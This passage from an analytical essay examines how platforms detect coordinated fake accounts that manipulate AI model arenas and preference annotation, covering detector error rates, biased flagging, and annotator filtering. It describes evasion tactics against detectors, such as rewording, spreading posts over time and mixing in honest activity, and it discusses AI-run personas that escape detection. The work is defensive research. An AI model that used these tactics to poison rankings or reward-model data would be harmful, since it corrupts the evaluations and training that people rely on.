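Unfortunately, the formula also discounts real people whose votes are correlated. Suppose 1,000 Japanese speakers vote in an arena and tend to prefer models that write good Japanese, which gives their votes a correlation of 0.1. The formula counts them as 9.9 people, and another thousand speakers would raise the total by less than 0.1. If an operator makes fifty accounts vote independently most of the time, so that their correlation is also 0.1, the accounts count as 8.5 people, nearly as many as the 1,000 Japanese speakers.

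The formula suits questions with a right answer better than questions about what people want. If 1,000 people want better Japanese for the same reason, there are still 1,000 people who want it.

Research on councils of delegates also suggests that honest agreement shouldn't automatically reduce a group's influence. Kirsch and Langner (2012), in *The fate of the square root law for correlated voting*, consider bodies such as the EU's Council of Ministers, where each country's delegate casts one weighted vote. If citizens voted independently, as if tossing coins, a fair weight would be proportional to the square root of the country's population. The typical margin among 10,000 independent voters is only about 100 votes, so their delegate shouldn't count as if all 10,000 agreed.

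When citizens share opinions, the margin can be thousands of votes, which justifies a larger weight. *Collective Bias Models in Two-Tier Voting Systems and the Democracy Deficit* (2021) analyses such a model and finds that the best weights are usually a constant plus an amount proportional to population. These results depend on knowing how many real people each delegate represents. Fifty accounts that agree should have about fifty times the influence of one person if they belong to fifty people, but only the influence of one person if a single operator runs them all.

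### Which honest people lose influence

These methods make different assumptions, so the objection that limits on groups also silence real communities applies to some of them much more than to others.

| Method | What it relies on | Honest people who may lose influence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Certified corruption budget | Knowing whether an attacker could alter genuine votes or only add forged ones | Nobody, since it leaves the ranking unchanged |
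| Solidago | Email addresses that are hard to get in bulk, and careful vouching | People with neither an accepted address nor a voucher |
| SumUp | Few links from honest users to fake accounts, and a well-placed collector | People with few links, and communities far from the collector |
| Trusted ratings | A known minimum share of reliable raters who agree with the company | People whose taste differs from the company's |
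| Discount for agreement | Honest contributors who vary more than fake ones | Communities with shared tastes |

Solidago doesn't penalise agreement, so if fifty fully trusted people like the same video, each keeps a full vote. But it does disadvantage people whose employer or university isn't on the list of accepted domains, and this could exclude much of a country or profession.

SumUp doesn't examine agreement either, and its results depend heavily on which community the collector belongs to. *An Analysis of Social Network-Based Sybil Defenses* (Viswanath, Post and colleagues, 2010) compared it with three similar methods on an artificial network of two 256-member communities with few links between them. All four methods ranked the trusted account's own community above the other, although neither contained fake accounts. The paper found the same preference in real networks and concludes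 that honest users outside the local community are hard to tell from Sybil accounts. An operator can exploit this preference by forming a few links to people close to the trusted account.

SumUp can use several collectors, so a platform could choose one from each large community, but the platform would first have to know which communities exist and whom to trust in each. An arena can avoid part of the problem more simply by ranking models separately for each language. Japanese speakers would then be compared with one another, and their shared preference for good Japanese wouldn't make them look like a coordinated group.

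For the remaining cases, a platform could weight the accounts to reflect its uncertainty about who controls them. If evidence such as shared payment details suggests an 80% chance that fifty accounts belong to one operator and a 20% chance that they belong to fifty people, the expected number of people is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 50, or 10.8. Giving the group 10.8 votes in total would remove most of an operator's advantage. But if the accounts belonged to fifty honest people, each would lose nearly four-fifths of their vote.

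## Error rates and harm to honest contributors

A platform can say that fifty accounts have an 80% chance of sharing an operator only if it knows how often its detector has been right about similar groups. To find out, someone has to run the detector on accounts already known either to share an operator or to be independent. Such accounts are hard to get, and every source of them leaves out some kinds of operator.

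### Where known cases come from

Most research on coordinated accounts studies accounts that a platform has removed. In *Labeled Datasets for Research on Information Operations*, Seckin, Pote and colleagues (2024) collected the posts of 26 campaigns that a social media platform had attributed to state actors. For comparison, they added 13 million posts by 303,000 other accounts that had used the same hashtags on the same days as the campaigns. *Information Operations Exploit APIs to Manipulate Social Media* (2026) uses all 26 datasets from this collection.

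Removed accounts include only those the old detector could find. If that detector looked for copied text, a new one that does the same will score well, because the test leaves out operators who reworded everything. The sample also depends on the platform's rules. *Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (Mannocci, Mazza and colleagues, 2024) quotes a 2019 Facebook definition that required fake accounts to be central to an operation, which would have excluded bribed annotators working under their own names.

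A detector can look worse than it is if some of the supposedly honest accounts used for comparison are fake. Seckin and colleagues warn that some of their comparison accounts may belong to unlabelled spammers. Suppose 100 of 10,000 comparison accounts are fake, and a detector flags 90 of these and 10 honest ones. Its false alarm rate will appear to be 1%, although the true rate is about 0.1%.

A detector's good scores on old data often don't carry over to new data. Hays and Schutzman (2023), in *Simplistic Collection and Labeling Practices Limit the Utility of Benchmark Datasets*, found that very simple rules did almost as well as the best Twitter bot detectors on most datasets, because the scores reflected how researchers had collected and labelled each dataset. Vargas, Emami and Traynor (2020), in *On the Detection of Disinformation Campaign Activity with Network Analysis*, trained a detector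 on Twitter campaigns and tested it on later activity. About 98% of what it flagged was correct when the activity came from the same campaigns, but this fell to 60% for campaigns that were not in its training data.

Buying fake votes or reviews gives more reliable labels because the buyer knows what they ordered. But this method covers only sellers who deal with strangers, so it misses a developer that quietly promotes its own model. Some of the accounts used may also belong to real people whose devices the seller has hijacked.

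Confessions can reveal methods that left no trace, but people may exaggerate or be mistaken, as may be true of the Reddit user who claimed to have moved the Chatbot Arena ranking. Court records are more trustworthy because investigators can seize computers and demand bank records, but prosecutors tend to pursue large schemes such as 3ve. Official releases can also be incomplete. A US congressional committee published 3,517 Facebook advertisements bought by Russia's Internet Research Agency, but it published no ordinary accounts to compare the buyers with.

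Testers can also plant the fake accounts themselves, as in the study of conference reviewers. They then know exactly what the detector missed, which they can't learn from any of the other sources. But planted accounts use only tricks the testers thought of.

### One million accounts, 1,000 fakes

Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the accounts it flags. Suppose a platform has a million accounts, of which 1,000 are fake. A detector that catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 1% of honest users will flag 900 fake accounts and 9,990 honest ones, so only about one in twelve flagged accounts will be fake.

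The false alarm rate matters much more here than the share of fakes caught. If the detector caught all 1,000 fakes, still only 9% of the flagged accounts would be fake. Reducing false alarms helps far more:

| Honest users wrongly flagged | False alarms | Fakes caught | Share of flagged accounts that are fake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 9,990 | 900 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 900 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 900 | 90% |

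Showing that a detector has reached the last row takes a lot of data. If it flags none of 1,000 accounts that the platform knows to be honest, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 0.3%, which would mean about 3,000 false alarms. To rule out a rate above 0.01%, the platform would need to test the detector on about 30,000 such accounts and get no false alarms.

A second check can help if it makes different mistakes. If it also catches 90% of fakes and flags 1% of honest users, and its errors are independent of the first detector's, 810 fakes and about 100 honest users will fail both. But colleagues in one office may share a network address and work the same hours, so an address check and a timing check will tend to flag the same honest people. If the second check flags 20% of the honest users who failed the first, about 2,000 honest users will fail both, more than twice the number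 of fakes.

### AI-run personas

A detector that catches 90% of today's fake accounts may catch far fewer once AI runs them. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn of AI-controlled personas that keep their own identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in different words, and adapt to people's reactions with little supervision. Detectors generally look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, so personas with different slang and posting times could escape detection. Westwood showed with a survey agent that one AI persona can pass for a person, but Schroeder and colleagues worry about thousands working together. Their article, published in *Science* in 2026, is a forecast and contains no detection tests.

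In *TeleTwin*, Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026) have since measured how well detectors find AI-written campaigns. They planted fictional campaigns among real posts from up to 195 Telegram channels, published during the 2025 conflicts in Gaza and Iran. Each campaign had 5, 10 or 20 fake channels. Every fake channel imitated the style of a real one, published ten ordinary posts a day as cover, and added one or four posts pushing the campaign's claim.

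The older checks were easy to evade. Searching for identical text found every copy-and-paste campaign but did no better than chance once each channel reworded the message. Searching for simultaneous posts failed when the campaign spread its posts over six hours, and searching for shared links failed when it left out links.

Comparing meaning worked much better. Two posts match if they have very similar embeddings and appear within six hours of each other. The detector then calculates

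tie between two channels = matching pairs of posts / √(posts by A × posts by B)

and adds up each channel's five strongest ties. Suppose the detector matches only the campaign's own posts. A channel that makes four campaign posts a day publishes 14 in total, so each tie is 4/14, or 0.29, and its score is 1.4. With one campaign post a day, each tie is 1/11 and the score is 0.45. In a week of real data without any planted campaign, the median channel scored 0.14 and a tenth of channels scored above 0.44. A quiet campaign therefore looks much like the most repetitive honest channels.

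The results fit this calculation. With four campaign posts a day, at least 87% of the highest-scoring channels were fake, even when half of them wrote in Russian and half in English. With one post a day and a vague claim, on average no more than one of the top ten was fake. An arena voter or someone rating a chatbot would usually leave much less text than these channels did.

Honest people's use of AI could make detection harder still. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also planted campaigns in a simulation where one language model wrote for all the honest channels. The honest channels were about 40 times as similar to one another as real channels are, and comparing meaning detected the campaigns little better than chance. Real data could come to resemble this simulation if many honest annotators ask the same chatbot to write their explanations. According to *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating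 the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026), AI agents can also reproduce the patterns of a campaign without a human directing them, so similar behaviour may not always indicate a human operator.

### Who gets flagged by mistake

Detection errors affect some groups of honest contributors more than others. To catch 80% of the fake channels in one quiet campaign, Antonakaki and Ioannidis had to accept flagging 17% of honest ones. Their detector flagged 30% of the honest channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 27% of those aligned with Iran, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab channels, and none of the Israeli ones. A different detector, which compared words instead of meaning, flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war between Iran and Israel. The groups are small, but a platform can't assume a detector that is fair to one community will be fair to another.

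Many of the wrongly flagged channels relayed the same news agencies or state media. Shared events can also cause false positives. Vargas and colleagues found that their detector misclassified members of the US Congress as a disinformation campaign around the 2019 State of the Union address, and British members of parliament around Remembrance Sunday.

Enthusiastic fans can look like a coordinated group too. Graphika's *(Don’t) Blame it on the Bots* (2025) reports that K-pop communities produced more than 6 billion tweets in 2019, a volume that can look automated. Graphika sells analysis of online communities, so it has an interest in arguing that simple bot detection is not enough. But Post45's *Bots and Binaries on the Failure of Human Verification* (2023) describes a case from February 2020, when YouTube removed millions of views from a new video by the band BTS as a precaution against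 bots, while fans were trying to break a viewing record together.

Some fans are hard to classify even with full information. DFRLab's *K-Pop Goes Info Ops* describes BTS supporters who ran several accounts each and were nearly impossible to tell from bots. A fan who runs five accounts sincerely likes the band, but should not count as five people. Detectors can often find coordination, but *Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior and Information Spreading on Twitter* (2025) notes that researchers have had only limited success in separating authentic from inauthentic coordination.

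Speakers of small languages may be especially likely to be wrongly flagged because they have fewer news sources and fewer models that write their language well, so their opinions and subjects will overlap more. Average error rates would hide this, since a detector could wrongly flag all 500 Icelandic speakers among a million users and add only 0.05 percentage points to its overall false alarm rate. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested only English and Russian, so their results don't show how Hebrew, Arabic or Persian channels would fare.

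### How filtering annotators changes the labels

In paid annotation, people with minority views can lose influence even when no one accuses them of collusion. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) finds that demographic groups have different safety priorities, and that majority voting suppresses some of their perspectives. It also finds that some annotators misread the task and judged the whole conversation instead of the chatbot's last answer. Annotators who share such a misunderstanding will make the same errors without coordinating.

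*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) measured what happens when a company removes inconsistent annotators. It used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of 150 requests to an AI from 0 to 100. The more consistent half of the annotators rated requests 13 points higher on average. Ghafouri and colleagues then repeatedly drew five annotators and checked whether most of them rated a request above 50.

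Li and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of requests, but their appendix suggests a smaller effect. Keeping only the consistent half changed 17 of the 150 verdicts, or 11%, and keeping only the inconsistent half changed 11 verdicts. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Verdicts on ordinary data would probably change less often, because Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests.

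Even so, the filter systematically favoured stricter judgements. A reward model trained on the filtered labels would learn from different verdicts. Ghafouri and colleagues did not train one and left open whether filtering would improve it. They also found that age, politics and other personal traits barely predicted who was inconsistent. So a company could confirm that its remaining annotators were as diverse as before without noticing that it had removed the more lenient ones.

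The definition of consistency may explain part of the result. Ghafouri and colleagues compared how much a person's ratings varied within a theme, such as self-harm, with how much they varied across random requests. By this measure, someone who rates every request about self-harm near 90 looks more consistent than someone who gives 10 to a question about prevention and 90 to a request for methods, although the second person may have read more carefully.

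Showing people the same comparison twice, as Liu and colleagues propose, avoids that problem but produces false alarms of its own. In another part of the study, people's ratings differed by more than 30 points for 17% of pairs of requests with the same meaning. One person rated the same reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Before a company dismisses anyone for inconsistent ratings, it needs to know how often its careful annotators are inconsistent.

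### Secrecy and privacy

Outsiders have good reason to check a platform's error rates. Schroeder and colleagues point out that fake accounts can inflate the activity figures that bring in revenue, so a platform may not be eager to find them. They call for public audits, access for researchers, and prompt notice to people whose accounts a platform has flagged, so they can challenge mistakes. They also warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish platforms selectively.

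Promptly telling users that they have been flagged also helps people who run coordinated accounts. Someone with 1,000 accounts can make each behave slightly differently, see which ones the platform flags, and work out the detection rule. This is why TTS Arena leaves suspicious votes out of its ranking without telling the voter. But honest voters can't appeal if they don't know their votes aren't being counted.

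A platform could publish its error rates for each language and region and the kinds of evidence it uses, but show the exact thresholds only to an independent auditor. An arena could wait a month before notifying voters, since an honest voter loses little by the delay. But a labelling company should tell annotators immediately if it withholds their pay, even if this gives an operator useful information.

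Collecting more identity data would reduce some errors but expose people to other harms. Schroeder and colleagues note that millions of people online have no identification, that biometric checks threaten privacy, and that criminals can hijack verified accounts. Requiring real names could also endanger dissidents. Schroeder and colleagues suggest letting verified people post anonymously and rechecking them periodically.

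Deleting data quickly can also harm honest people. If a platform bans two flatmates for sharing an address and then deletes its logs, the flatmates can't show that they used different devices. The platform could delete most people's network addresses after a few weeks but keep those of flagged accounts until the appeal period ends. For research, Seckin and colleagues removed locations and replaced account names with codes that still show who interacted with whom. This protects people but makes it harder for outsiders to check whether a label was correct.

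### A fair test with planted groups

A test on AI data should start with real records, since simulated contributors may be far too similar. Released arena votes would work, as would the preference dataset that Zhang and colleagues published. Testers could add groups of 5, 20, 50 and 200 accounts to a copy of the data. To imitate bribery, they could also change some labels from real annotators. Each group should make several levels of effort to blend in:

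- The accounts always favour the target and act within minutes of one another.
- They reword their text and spread their activity over several days.
- They also contribute honestly nine times out of ten.
- A separate team that knows the detector's rules designs their behaviour and can try several times.

*Large Language Models and Social Media Information Integrity* (2026) warns that random samples of honest accounts inflate a detector's scores, and recommends comparing fakes with very active honest users. It also recommends testing on later periods and on other platforms. Testers should set the detector's threshold before testing and use groups that were not in its training data. A reviewer should also examine the false alarms, because some accounts counted as honest may belong to real operators.

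Testers also need to plant many groups, not just many accounts. A detector that finds all ten planted groups of 50 accounts has caught 500 fakes but passed only ten separate tests. It could still miss about a quarter of such groups.

The results should include the share of planted accounts and groups found, the false alarms in each community, and how much influence the attack kept. Measuring influence takes four versions of the ranking or reward model. Suppose a group tries to make a reward model favour a brand, and the testers record how often it prefers answers that praise the brand:

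| Planted group | Detector removes accounts | Model prefers the brand |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No | No | 50% |
| Yes | No | 62% |
| Yes | Yes | 53% |
| No | Yes | 47% |

The attack raised the figure by 12 points without the detector, from 50% to 62%, and by 6 points with it, from 47% to 53%, so half the attack's influence remained. The detector lowers the figure to 47% even without an attack (last row) because it removes honest people who like the brand. Comparing the final 53% with the original 50% would therefore overstate the detector's effect, suggesting that it removed three-quarters of the attack's influence.

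Testers who plant accounts in a copy of old data can't test checks on devices, payment details or network addresses, because the planted accounts have none. To test these checks, they would have to open accounts on the live platform with its permission, and the platform would have to keep those accounts' votes out of the public ranking and the training data.
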